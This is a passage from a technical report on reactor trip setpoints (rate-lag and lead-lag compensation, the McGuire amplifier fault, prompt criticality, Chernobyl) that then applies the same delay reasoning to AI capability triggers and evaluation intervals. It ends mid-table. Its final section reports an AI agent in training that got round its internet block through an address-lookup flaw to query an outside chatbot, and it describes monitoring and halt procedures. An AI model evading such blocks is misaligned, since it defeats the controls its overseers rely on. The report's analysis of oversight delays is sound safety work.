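| Reactor period | Peak as a multiple of the setpoint, uncompensated | The same, compensated | Highest setpoint that keeps the peak to 120%, uncompensated | The same, compensated |
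|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 1.03 | 1.00 | 117% | 120% |
| 26 s | 1.10 | 1.01 | 109% | 119% |
| 10 s | 1.28 | 1.04 | 94% | 116% |
| 5 s | 1.64 | 1.13 | 73% | 106% |
| 1 s | 11.1 | 4.2 | 11% | 29% |

Without compensation, the setpoint has to be below full power for periods shorter than about 14 seconds. With compensation, this is true only for periods shorter than about 4 seconds. Compensation works less well on short periods because the lead extends the current rise in a straight line, while the power curves upward. On a 1-second period it reduces the peak by more than half, but a setpoint low enough to protect the reactor would still be too low for it to run at full power.

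### Trips on the change alone

A rate-lag circuit produces an output only while the signal is changing. Engineers write it as

τ·s / (1 + τ·s)

This equals 1 − 1/(1 + τ·s), so the output is the signal minus a lagged copy of itself. When the signal is steady, the copy catches up and the output is zero. After a sudden jump, the output equals the whole jump and then fades with time constant τ. On a steady ramp, the copy falls behind by r × τ, and the output settles at that value.

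Westinghouse plants use such a circuit for the high flux rate trip. According to the NRC manual, it subtracts a lagged power signal from the actual one, amplifies the difference, and trips at a change of 5 per cent of rated power with a time constant of 2 seconds. The channel trips on a sudden jump of 5 points or on a sustained ramp faster than 2.5 points per second, because at that rate the lagged signal settles 2.5 × 2 = 5 points behind the actual one.

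The manual also describes this setting as a 5 per cent change in 2 seconds, which is slightly misleading. On a ramp of exactly 2.5 points per second, the output is only 3.2 points after 2 seconds and approaches 5 without reaching it. A faster ramp triggers the trip after

t = −τ × ln(1 − 5/(r × τ))

On a ramp of 5 points per second, the rate trip acts after 1.4 seconds, when power has risen by 6.9 points. At 3 points per second, it acts after 3.6 seconds, when power has risen by 10.8 points. If the reactor starts at full power, the ordinary high flux trip at 109 per cent would act first on the slower ramp. By this formula, the rate trip acts first only above about 3.4 points per second.

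The rate trip is meant mainly for sudden changes, such as the ejection of a control rod. A second bistable trips on an equally rapid fall in power, which may mean that one or more rods have dropped into the core. Because the output fades within seconds, each bistable latches once it switches, and an operator has to reset it by hand. Operators cannot block either trip. A technician testing either trip has to change the test signal quickly, because a slow calibration would never trigger it.

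A trip of this kind can also use pressure. *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Tuley and Miller, 1984) lists a protective signal at Comanche Peak for a rapid fall in steamline pressure, separate from the signal for low pressure.

### The Westinghouse temperature trips

The two most elaborate compensated trips at Westinghouse plants use ΔT, the difference in coolant temperature between the reactor vessel's outlet and inlet. ΔT is nearly proportional to core power as long as the water leaving the core does not boil. The overpower trip protects the fuel from melting at its centre, and the overtemperature trip prevents a film of steam from covering the cladding.

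Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues (1977), in *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip*, gave the equations. The electronics continuously calculate a setpoint for each channel, and the reactor trips when ΔT exceeds it in two channels. For the overtemperature trip, the setpoint is

K1 − K2 × (1 + τ1·s)/(1 + τ2·s) × (T − Tn) + K3 × (P − Pn) − f(ΔI)

T is the average coolant temperature, P is the pressure in the pressuriser, and Tn and Pn are their normal values at full power. K1, K2 and K3 are constants. Higher temperature lowers the setpoint, and higher pressure raises it because water at higher pressure boils at a higher temperature. The last term lowers the setpoint if the core produces too much of its power near the top or the bottom.

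For the overpower trip, the setpoint is

K4 − K5 × τ3·s/(1 + τ3·s) × T − K6 × (T − Tn) − f(ΔI)

The K5 term is a rate-lag circuit and acts only while the temperature is changing. The K6 term corrects for the effect of temperature on the coolant's density and heat capacity, which slightly alters the relation between ΔT and power. The typical setpoint, without the correction terms or any allowance for instrument error, is equivalent to 118 per cent of normal power.

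Ellenberger and colleagues gave typical time constants of 30 seconds for τ1, 4 seconds for τ2 and 10 seconds for τ3. They put K5 at 0.02 per degree Fahrenheit, or 2 per cent of the full-power ΔT. Suppose the average temperature rises steadily by 0.5°F per second:

- In the overtemperature trip, the lead-lag output runs 26 seconds, or 13°F, ahead. With a K2 of 0.0133 per degree, the original value at the McGuire plant in North Carolina, this lowers the setpoint by a further 17 per cent of the full-power ΔT.
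- In the overpower trip, the rate-lag output settles at 5°F, which lowers the setpoint by 10 per cent of the full-power ΔT.

When the temperature stops rising, both reductions fade, although the overtemperature setpoint stays lower if the temperature remains high.

The measured ΔT has a lead-lag circuit of its own, typically with a lead of 8 seconds and a lag of 3 seconds. On a steady ramp, the 5-second difference would exactly cancel a thermometer lag of 5 seconds, which is close to the 5.5 seconds that Millstone allows.

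The 26-second lead on the average temperature is much longer than any thermometer's delay. It also has to cover the time the coolant takes to reach the thermometers, which in this design sit in small bypass pipes. Those pipes also absorb heat, which slows the signal further. Ellenberger and colleagues chose the time constants by simulating the whole plant, rather than simply adding up the delays, so that the accident analysis met its limits with as few unnecessary trips as possible. If a plant's pipes or thermometers are changed, the old time constants may no longer be suitable.

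The NRC accepted the design in 1986. Its reviewers concluded that the equations properly accounted for delays in the instruments and piping, but they did not review the computer programs used for the calculations.

### A setpoint that follows the power

Combustion Engineering, another American reactor maker, used a different method for its variable overpower trip. Instead of adding a rate term to the power signal, the electronics move the setpoint along with the power but limit how fast it can rise. Combustion Engineering's *Calculation of Trip Setpoint Values, Plant Protection System* (1984) gives three settings for Palo Verde:

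- The setpoint normally stays 9.8 percentage points above the measured power.
- It can rise by no more than 10.6 points per minute, or 0.18 per second.
- It can never exceed 110 per cent.

If power rises slowly, the setpoint stays ahead of it. If power rises faster than the setpoint can, it closes the 9.8-point gap and trips the reactor. On a steady ramp of r points per second, this takes

t = 9.8 / (r − 0.18)

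Power rising from 50 per cent at 1 point per second reaches the setpoint after 12 seconds, at 62 per cent. With a fixed setpoint of 110 per cent, the reactor would trip after 60 seconds. A routine load increase of 5 per cent per minute, the rate in an NRC training exercise for a Westinghouse plant, would never reach the rate-compensated setpoint.

The advantage disappears at full power, where the setpoint can be only 110 per cent and the trip works like an ordinary fixed one. The variable setpoint therefore mainly protects a reactor at part power, when a fixed setpoint would be far above the starting power.

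A rate-compensated trip also avoids much of the usual allowance for measurement error. The accident analysis assumed a ceiling of 116 per cent for broken steam and feedwater pipes. Combustion Engineering subtracted 5.2 points from that for error, and almost another point to make reportable deviations less likely. It subtracted only 0.2 points from the assumed gap of 10 points, presumably because a detector that reads 3 points low also lowers the setpoint by 3 points, so most of the error cancels. The limit on how fast the setpoint can move depends on an electronic clock, for which the company allowed an error of 0.4 points per minute.

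### NuScale's level and rate trips on the same ramp

NuScale's draft table for the US460 also lists a high power rate trip, at a change of 7.5 per cent of rated power in 30 seconds. Its assumed delay is 2.0 seconds, the same as for the high power trip at 115 per cent. Suppose power rises from 100 per cent by 5 points per second:

| Trip | Signal crosses the limit | Trip takes effect | Power at that moment |
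|---|---|---|---|
| High power | 3.0 s | 5.0 s | 125% |
| High power rate | 1.5 s | 3.5 s | 117.5% |

The second row assumes that the rate trip responds as soon as power has changed by more than 7.5 points. NuScale's table does not include a formula, and the result depends on how the electronics calculate the rate. If they compare the power with its value 30 seconds earlier, the trip takes effect at 117.5 per cent, as in the table. With a rate-lag circuit and a time constant of 30 seconds, it would take effect at 117.7 per cent. If the electronics instead measured the slope over a very short interval and tripped at 0.25 points per second, the trip would take effect at about 110 per cent. If they needed a full 30 seconds of data after the ramp began, the high power trip would act first.

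On the first assumption, the rate trip acts at a power 7.5 points lower than the level trip on any steady ramp from full power that is fast enough to trigger it. It does not compensate for the delay. At 10 points per second, the rate trip takes effect at 127.5 per cent and the level trip at 135 per cent, each 10 points higher than at 5 points per second. With a lead-lag circuit that has a net lead of 2 seconds, the level trip would take effect at 115 per cent at either speed, once the lead had developed.

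A trip on the change in power has a much larger advantage below full power. The next table shows the power at which each kind of trip would send its signal on a steady ramp from 50 per cent, ignoring any delay in the channel. The NuScale column again assumes a comparison with the power 30 seconds earlier.

| Ramp, points per second | Fixed setpoint of 110% | Westinghouse flux rate trip | Combustion Engineering variable trip | NuScale rate trip |
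|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110% | No trip | 110% | No trip |
| 0.5 | 110% | No trip | 65% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 110% | No trip | 62% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 110% | 57% | 60% | 57.5% |

A slow enough ramp triggers neither of the pure rate trips, so a plant that uses either one also needs a trip on the level. The variable trip already includes a level trip, its 110 per cent ceiling.

During start-up, when power can grow exponentially, a limit in points per second would help little because the rise is tiny at first. NuScale's start-up trip instead responds to the rate of change of the logarithm of power, which is constant for a given reactor period. Its limit is three tenfold increases per minute, which equals a period of 8.7 seconds.

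### A proposal for CANDU reactors

CANDU reactors have many detectors inside the core, and their overpower trips have traditionally had fixed setpoints. Laratta (2013), in *Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error*, objected that engineers calculate these setpoints for a slow rise that is uniform across the core. Laratta proposed calculating each detector's setpoint continuously as

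maximum setpoint × (detector reading − its rate of change) / highest detector reading

When the readings are steady, the detector with the highest reading has the maximum setpoint, and the others have proportionally lower ones. When the readings rise, subtracting their rate of change lowers the setpoints. Laratta estimated that this would give the shutdown system about one more second to stop a rise in power.

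The formula subtracts the highest reading's rate of change, in points per second, from the maximum setpoint, which is equivalent to a lead of about one second. For example, if the maximum setpoint is 120 per cent and the highest reading climbs by 5 points per second, the trip occurs at about 115 per cent, one second before the reading would reach 120.

The formula has no lag to limit noise. A practical circuit would need one, and the delay it adds would use up part of the second gained. Laratta also acknowledged that the published circuit diagram leaves out the clamps the circuit would require.

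The paper suggests a similar rate term for the high-pressure trip, to prevent a brief overpressure. According to the paper, the existing CANDU trip on the rate of change of the logarithm of power can trip falsely at very low power, because clouds of neutron-absorbing poison can make the signal change by more than 15 per cent per second. Laratta proposed replacing this trip with one that combines the level and the rate.

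### Noise and false trips

Rapid fluctuations have a high rate of change even when they are small, so a lead amplifies them. For a ripple of angular frequency ω, a lead-lag circuit multiplies the size of the signal by

√(1 + (ω × τ1)²) / √(1 + (ω × τ2)²)

The compensator's gain is close to 1 for slow changes and approaches τ1/τ2 for fast ones. When the input steps suddenly, the output jumps by τ1/τ2 times the step and then settles back to the true value.

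| Signal | Lead | Lag | Head start on a ramp | Greatest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature, overtemperature trip | 30 s | 4 s | 26 s | 7.5 times |
| ΔT | 8 s | 3 s | 5 s | 2.7 times |
| Steam pressure | 50 s | 5 s | 45 s | 10 times |

With the original K2 at McGuire, a sudden false change of 1°F in the average temperature would move the overtemperature setpoint by 10 per cent of the full-power ΔT. Ellenberger and colleagues warned that a longer lead makes the setpoint noisier and leaves less room for normal operation. One advantage of the separate lead-lag circuit on ΔT was that it might let designers shorten the lead on the average temperature.

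The design also includes a filter, a simple lag that engineers can set to 2 seconds. A ripple that repeats once a second grows to 7.5 times its original size without the filter, but shrinks to 0.6 times with it. The filter also delays the signal by 2 seconds on a steady ramp, which is a small part of the 26-second head start on the average temperature but two-fifths of the 5-second head start on ΔT. Plants with slow thermometers can set the filter to zero because the thermometer itself smooths the signal. A plant that installs faster thermometers may therefore need the filter and lose some of the time it gained.

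A rate-lag circuit does not amplify fast noise, since its maximum amplification is 1, but its threshold is lower. At full power, a flux trip set at 109 per cent leaves 9 points for fluctuations, while the rate trip responds to a sudden change of 5 points. According to the NRC manual, designers chose the rate setpoints so that normal operating changes would not reach them.

Filtering cannot prevent every unnecessary trip, because a real rise may stop by itself. Suppose power climbs from 100 to 106 per cent in 3 seconds and then levels off. The output of a circuit with a lead of 8 seconds and a lag of 3 seconds would reach 112 per cent by the end of the climb. With a setpoint of 110 per cent, the reactor would trip even though its power never exceeded 106. Designers have to accept some such trips, because nobody can tell during the climb whether the power will level off.

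The lead can also prevent false trips, because the compensated signal falls sooner than the measured one when power falls. This may be why Ellenberger and colleagues say that one reason for the compensation is to reduce unnecessary trips after a sudden loss of electrical load.

Rate compensation is a poor choice for a signal whose first movement is misleading. When a steam generator suddenly has to supply more steam, its indicated water level rises at first, although it contains no more water. A lead would exaggerate this rise. The level control system the NRC describes uses a 5-second lag instead, so that it does not respond immediately to the false change.

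### An amplifier that reached its limit

Compensation also adds electronics that can fail in ways a fixed setpoint cannot. In July 1991, engineers at McGuire were adjusting the overtemperature trip for a new load of fuel when they found that the lead-lag amplifier for average temperature had too much gain. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991) describes the fault at McGuire and at Catawba, another Duke Power plant.

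The amplifier could output at most 10 volts. The circuit was supposed to work from 530 to 630°F, but the amplifier reached its limit at about 597°F at McGuire and 592°F at Catawba. Above those temperatures, the setpoint no longer fell as the coolant got hotter. McGuire had operated this way since 1983, and Catawba since it started up.

The fault came from a change meant to make the trip more sensitive to temperature. At McGuire, the company had raised K2 from 0.0133 to 0.0222 per degree when it introduced a new fuel type. At Catawba, it had raised K2 from the same starting value to 0.02401, after an event at McGuire showed that the setpoints needed adjusting. Both times, it applied Westinghouse's scaling method to the new value in a way that made the amplifier's gain greater than 1.

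The saturation temperatures are consistent with this explanation. If 10 volts represented the whole 100°F range at a gain of 1, saturation after 67°F at McGuire implies a gain of about 1.5, and 62°F at Catawba implies about 1.6. Scaling these gains back to the original K2 gives about 0.9 for both plants, consistent with the NRC's account that McGuire's gain was originally below 1.

With McGuire's new K2, the setpoint would be too high by 22 per cent of the full-power ΔT when the coolant was 10°F above the saturation temperature. In a fast rise, the amplifier would also saturate at a lower coolant temperature, because its output runs ahead of the temperature. With the typical time constants and a ramp of 0.5°F per second, it would reach its limit at about 584°F instead of 597°F. The compensation would then stop working properly during the fast rises for which it was needed.

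The overtemperature trip is the main protection in some rod withdrawals and a backup in several other events. The notice describes no accident in which the fault mattered. Technicians can detect a saturated amplifier, unlike a slow sensor, with a steady calibration, but only if they test it above the temperature at which it saturates.

Duke Power replaced resistors to redistribute the gain and had corrected both plants by 19 July, two days after it notified the NRC. On 31 July, Commonwealth Edison reported similar settings at its Braidwood and Byron plants in Illinois. Some other plants had avoided the problem with a different scaling method, or had noticed it during scaling and modified their circuits.

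## When is a transient too fast for any trip setpoint?

On a reactor period of 1 second, a trip would have to come at 29 per cent of full power to hold the peak to 120 per cent, even with rate compensation. In some accidents the period could fall to about a hundredth of a second. Power can then multiply many times before a rod moves, and no setpoint above normal operating power is early enough. Protection has to come from physical effects that slow the chain reaction by themselves, and from limits that keep such a rise from starting.

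### Prompt and delayed neutrons

More than 99 per cent of the neutrons from fission are prompt neutrons, which appear almost instantly. The rest, about 0.7 per cent for uranium-235, are delayed neutrons, which come from the radioactive decay of fission products about 13 seconds later on average. The NRC manual on Westinghouse plants gives the lifetime of a prompt neutron as about 0.0001 seconds. Averaged over both kinds, one generation of neutrons takes about 0.1 seconds, a thousand times longer.

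Suppose each generation is 0.1 per cent larger than the last. With ten generations a second, power grows by about 1 per cent in one second. If all the neutrons were prompt, there would be 10,000 generations in that second and power would grow about 22,000-fold.

A reactor is prompt critical when prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction. The delayed neutrons then no longer hold back the rise. Engineers often measure reactivity in dollars, where one dollar is the amount that makes a balanced reactor prompt critical, or about 700 pcm with uranium-235. Above one dollar, the reactor period is approximately

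T = Λ / (ρ − β)

Here Λ is the time between prompt generations, ρ is the reactivity and β is the delayed fraction. With the manual's figures, a reactivity of $1.50 gives a period of 29 milliseconds. Seabrook allows its high flux trip 0.5 seconds to respond, and by the exponential formula power would grow by a factor of about 40 million in that time. Physical effects would stop the rise long before then, and according to the manual they are the only thing that could.

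### A research reactor with a much faster trip

Research reactors can trip more quickly than power plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published a benchmark, a standard problem for comparing computer programs, based on an idealised 10-megawatt reactor in a pool of water. The rods start to move 25 milliseconds after power reaches the trip level of 12 megawatts, and they remove $10 of reactivity over the next half second.

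*TRACE Code Application to Low Operating Pressure Research Reactor Safety Analysis* (Rais, Novog and Hamidouche, 2014) compared the results of seven programs. *A Comparison of the PARET/ANL and RELAP5/MOD3 Codes* (Woodruff, Hanan and colleagues, 1996) included a case in which the trip fails. *Comparison of Safety Parameters and Transient Behavior* (Matos, Freese and Woodruff, 1983) had already covered larger insertions in a similar core. The table gives results for low-enriched fuel, in which about 20 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235. All the cases start from 1 watt.

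| Reactivity added | Does the reactor trip? | Peak power | Peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.09 per second | Yes | 12–13 MW | 72–81°C |
| $1.50 in half a second | Yes | 116–150 MW | 149–174°C |
| $1.50 in half a second | No | 282 MW | 263°C |
| $1.95 at once | Yes | 944 MW | 564°C |

With the same setpoint and delay, power overshoots by less than 10 per cent in the slow case and reaches about 10 to 12 times the setpoint in the fast one. In *Validation tests of SPACE code for analysis of reactivity insertion*, Kim, Park and colleagues calculated peaks of 151.0 and 149.8 megawatts for the fast case using two programs. These figures are all calculations, but most agree closely.

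In all seven calculations that Rais and colleagues compared, power in the fast case peaked about 40 milliseconds after it passed the trip level. By then the rods had been moving for only 15 milliseconds and had removed about $0.30 of reactivity. Bringing the reactor back below prompt critical required removing $0.50, so the heating of the core must have removed the rest.

Without that help, the reactor would have to trip at about 5 per cent of its normal power to keep the peak to 12 megawatts, according to a rough calculation. With the core data that Kim and colleagues list, the period at $1.50 is 12 milliseconds. Power grows by a factor of 8 during the 25-millisecond delay, and by a further factor of almost 3 while the rods remove the first $0.50, so it peaks at about 23 times the trip level.

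A trip that low is possible during start-up. But if the same $1.50 of reactivity entered all at once at full power, power would peak at about 23 times its normal level even with the setpoint exactly at full power.

### Rod ejection at a power plant

In a rod ejection, a control rod's housing breaks and the coolant pressure drives the rod out of the core. The NRC's *Issue 90*, which concerns anticipatory trips, considers whether an early trip would help. Anticipatory trips shut the reactor down at the very start of a disturbance, but the accident analyses do not rely on them. Inspectors had found that some older plants did little or no maintenance on these trips because their licences set no requirements for them.

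One anticipatory trip acts during start-up, at roughly 0.01 per cent of rated power, and the trips that back it up act at 25 per cent. The NRC staff concluded that a rod ejection, if it is significant at all, is too rapid for the earlier trip "to make much difference".

The arithmetic supports this. One setpoint is 2,500 times lower than the other, but on a 29-millisecond period power rises from the lower to the higher in less than a quarter of a second. The rods at a plant like Cook may then take up to 2.4 seconds to fall. On a 10-second period, which the staff also considered, the lower setpoint would trip the reactor 78 seconds earlier.

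The staff saw some value in the start-up trip, because another signal makes it more likely that the rods will go in at all. But they estimated that better maintenance would prevent less than one core melt from rod ejection in a trillion reactor-years. The figure is so small partly because they expected only one ejection in 100,000 reactor-years, and partly because other trips would usually work.

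### How feedback ends the rise

Doppler feedback comes from the uranium-238 in the fuel, so it starts as soon as the fuel warms, with no delay from a sensor, a relay or a falling rod.

A simple model shows what this does to the peak. Suppose all the reactivity enters before the fuel warms, and each unit of energy released then removes an amount b. Power stops rising when the feedback has cancelled the reactivity above prompt critical, which happens after an energy release of (ρ − β)/b. If the rods, the delayed neutrons and the loss of heat to the water are all left out, the result is

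peak power = (ρ − β)² / (2 × Λ × b)

Doubling the reactivity excess over one dollar makes the peak power four times as high. Neither the starting power nor any setpoint affects the peak.

The calculations by Matos and colleagues roughly follow this rule, although they include a trip. When the step grew from $1.65 to $1.95, the peak rose from 418 to 944 megawatts, a factor of 2.3, compared with 2.1 from the formula.

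A high power peak can do little damage if it is short. In the fast benchmark case, the low-enriched core released less than 3 megajoules before power peaked, and 3 megajoules is what it produces in 0.3 seconds of normal operation. The cladding therefore stayed far below 582°C, the melting point of its aluminium alloy, even though power reached more than ten times its normal level.

The strength of the feedback depends on the fuel. Highly enriched fuel contains little uranium-238, and Matos and colleagues calculated a Doppler effect about 40 times weaker in it than in one of the low-enriched designs. In a highly enriched core, the feedback comes mainly from the water warming and boiling, which happens later because heat must first leave the fuel.

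### Limits on how much reactivity can enter

Feedback cannot make every insertion harmless. In the highly enriched core, the cladding reached its melting point at a step of about $1.75 to $1.80 even though the reactor tripped. Without a trip, it melted at about $1.60, added over half a second. Steps and half-second ramps of the same size gave nearly the same temperatures, so the two figures are comparable, and the trip raised the tolerable insertion by only about 10 per cent. Limiting how much reactivity a rod or any other component can add protects the core much better.

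Large pressurised water reactors have such a limit partly because they control most of their reactivity with boron dissolved in the coolant, so they can run with almost all the rods fully withdrawn. Ejecting a rod that is already out of the core adds almost no reactivity. Operators must also keep the rods above a minimum height, which rises with power. The NRC manual explains this rule as a way to keep enough rod travel in reserve for a shutdown, but the rule also limits how much reactivity an ejected rod can add.

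### Chernobyl

Unit 4 at Chernobyl had neither dependable feedback nor a fast shutdown system when it exploded on 26 April 1986. It was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water boils in tubes that pass through blocks of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons, while the water mainly absorbs them, so reactivity rose as more of the water turned to steam. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), losing all the water from a core with fuel of the usual age would have added $4 to $5 of reactivity.

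The emergency rods took 18 seconds to enter the core fully, and their design made the first part of the movement dangerous. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, with water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully withdrawn. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose.

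A trip's overall effect on reactivity depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, cited research from after the accident which found that a trip strongly reduced reactivity with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, but increased it for the first eight seconds with only 7. The core held the equivalent of 6 to 8 rods just before the accident, according to calculations.

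The operators were running a turbine test at about 200 megawatts of heat, 6 per cent of full power. An operator pressed the trip button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was too high and rising too fast. By then it was above 530 megawatts, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that stopped before reaching the bottom.

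The initial cause of the surge is uncertain. The IAEA's advisers thought that falling coolant flow had probably added some reactivity, and that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". In three Soviet computer models, reactivity rose after the rods began to move, but none of the models reproduced the alarms three seconds later. Their peak power ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power. The evidence for the design fault is therefore stronger than that for the exact sequence of events.

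The commission concluded that once power had reached the trip levels, it could be too late to stop the reaction without substantial damage to the fuel. A lower setpoint would not have solved the problem, because an earlier trip would have inserted the same faulty rods. The operators had disabled a trip that responds to the loss of both turbines, and in 1986 the IAEA's advisers wrote that this trip would have saved the reactor. They withdrew that claim in 1992 because the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner.

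Soviet engineers later changed both the shutdown system and the core:

- They redesigned the rods to remove the water beneath the graphite, and cut the insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds.
- They added 24 fast rods that move through gas instead of water. These remove more than $2 in under 2.5 seconds.
- They added fixed absorbers and kept more rods in the core, which reduced the steam effect to about $1. They also began to change to more highly enriched fuel.

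The fast rods would still be too slow for a reactor period of a few hundredths of a second. They can protect the reactor only because the steam effect is now smaller, so a loss of water is much less likely to take the reactor far past prompt critical.

### Trips on the cause

Some trips respond to an event that will raise power or pressure, before either has changed. Many pressurised water reactors trip if the turbine's stop valves close or the oil pressure that holds them open falls. This trip is usually active only above a set power, such as 10 per cent.

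If this trip fails, trips on pressure, temperature or water level shut the reactor down a little later. By then a relief valve on the pressuriser has probably opened, and it may stick open and let coolant escape. In *Issue 90*, the NRC staff counted about two turbine-related events per reactor-year. They estimated that better maintenance of this trip would prevent about one small loss of coolant per 100,000 reactor-years and about one core melt per 4 million. That benefit is more than 100,000 times the benefit they found for the start-up trips in a rod ejection.

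A reactor can trip on the cause of a transient only if an instrument can detect an early sign of it. A closing valve provides such a sign, but an ejected rod gives almost no warning. The flux rate trip responds quickly to a rod ejection, but only after the neutron population has begun to grow.

### What the trip does after the first peak

A trip that is too late to prevent the first peak can still reduce the damage. In the $1.50 case that Woodruff and colleagues calculated, the cladding reached 158°C with the trip and 263°C without it. The 263°C figure is less certain because their other program predicted less boiling, and so higher temperatures, without the trip.

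The rods also keep the reactor shut down. Feedback lasts only while the core is hot, so the reactivity it cancelled returns as the fuel and water cool. Without the rods, power would settle at a level that kept the core hot enough to balance the added reactivity, or would rise again. In the benchmark, the rods remove $10 of reactivity, far more than the $1.50 that started the rise. The rods must go in to keep the reactor shut down, but it matters little whether they start to move after 25 milliseconds or half a second.

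## How early must an AI trigger be set if capability is rising quickly?

An AI trigger is a specified measurement result at which an AI developer must pause or add safeguards. Like a reactor trip, it takes effect after a delay. Developers test their models only at intervals and then need time to understand the results and decide what to do, and the models may keep improving in the meantime. The trigger must therefore be set below the dangerous level by at least as much as capability can rise during the delay. If the delay is three months, the gap must cover three months of progress, so it must be wider when progress is faster.

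The multiplication is as simple as for a pressure ramp, but the numbers are harder to find because AI developers have no agreed danger level or worst case, and few measured delays.

### From test result to halt

As in a trip channel, the delays follow one another:

| Step in an AI trigger | Closest counterpart in a reactor trip |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next evaluation | Interval between a digital channel's readings |
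| Drawing out the model's full ability | Sensor lag |
| Analysing the results | Signal processing |
| Deciding to act | Voting logic |
| Halting the work | Opening of the breakers and fall of the rods |

An evaluation is a set of tests of what a model can do. A model can cross the trigger level the day after one evaluation, and its developer may not find out until the next. A cautious developer therefore counts the whole interval between evaluations as delay.

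The same model may do more with better instructions, more tools or further training. Drawing out this ability is called elicitation. The effect resembles sensor lag, because measured ability rises towards true ability as testers improve their methods. Sometimes a gap shows up only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations before partly restoring access. Those were failures of behaviour, but testers can miss a capability in the same way.

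Analysis can take weeks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls the highest level of hacking ability "Critical". A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 18 August 2026, OpenAI had warned that its next model, Astra, might reach this level (reported in Japanese by 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did reach it, so the analysis took at least two weeks.

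OpenAI has a much faster procedure for alarms about what a model is doing during training. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the training run or evaluation immediately.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay comes from temporarily stored permissions to run the model, and engineers are working to eliminate it. If the Control Room fails, model output also stops, much as control rods fall when their magnets lose power.

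The halt itself can be a small part of the total response time, as an incident on 20 September shows. An AI agent, a model working through a task by itself, was supposed to have no internet access during training. It got around the block through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞. If the August procedure applied to this job, the decision took about five times as long as the rules allowed. A 35-second halt would be less than 0.5 per cent of the whole sequence.

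Better communication can shorten a delay of this kind. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests copying a channel that the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In the channel's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

For a capability trigger, though, saving a few hours matters little if the earlier steps take weeks or months. It can't go off until a test has been run, whereas a behaviour alarm can go off as soon as a monitor detects a problem.

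### Evaluation intervals and safety buffers

Developers can schedule evaluations by growth in effective compute instead of by months. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements such as more efficient algorithms. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took this approach in its 2023 policy. It also included an explicit buffer so that its tests would detect warning signs before a model reached the level of real concern.

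Hastings-Woodhouse compared three companies' intervals between evaluations in September 2025. OpenAI's was the shortest, with a new evaluation each time effective compute doubled or there was an algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold increase.

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln M / ln g years to grow by a factor of M. The growth rates in this table are invented:

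| Evaluation after growth of | At 10 times a year | At 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 6 times | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |

Spacing tests by effective compute has an advantage over a fixed calendar because the tests automatically become more frequent when growth speeds up. If a test is required at every fourfold increase, a model can never have more than four times the effective compute of the last one tested, however fast the company is moving.

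The later steps still take calendar time. Suppose elicitation, analysis and the decision together take two months, and training continues meanwhile. If effective compute grows 10 times a year, it increases by another factor of 1.5 during those steps, bringing the total growth since the last evaluation to nearly 6 times. At 100 times a year, the later steps add a factor of 2.2, and the total is 8.6 times. A trigger set at one-sixth of the effective compute the developer considers dangerous would therefore leave just enough margin at the first rate but not at the second.

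This all assumes that effective compute predicts capability. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it a better guide than raw computing power, but warns that the relation between training compute and performance is poorly understood and that some abilities surprise even a model's developers. She therefore recommends evaluating models at regular intervals (for example, every quarter), after effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows any of a list of abilities.

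OpenAI's rules have been changing since that comparison. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, in August 2026. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

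Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something similar for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

These checks, which happen at stages of a model's life, are easy for an outsider to follow. But a stage can last any length of time, so the checks alone don't limit how far capability rises between them. A developer that relies on them still needs an evaluation interval within each stage. It also matters which models the rules cover. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

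### A worked example with an index

Suppose evaluators rate models on a capability index, and developers agree that a score of 200 would be dangerous without new safeguards. The index rises by 16.4 points a year in a slower period and by 43.6 in a faster one. The whole delay is three months, or about 91 days, which this invented breakdown divides among the steps:

| Step | Time | Rise at 16.4 points a year | Rise at 43.6 points a year |
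|---|---|---|---|
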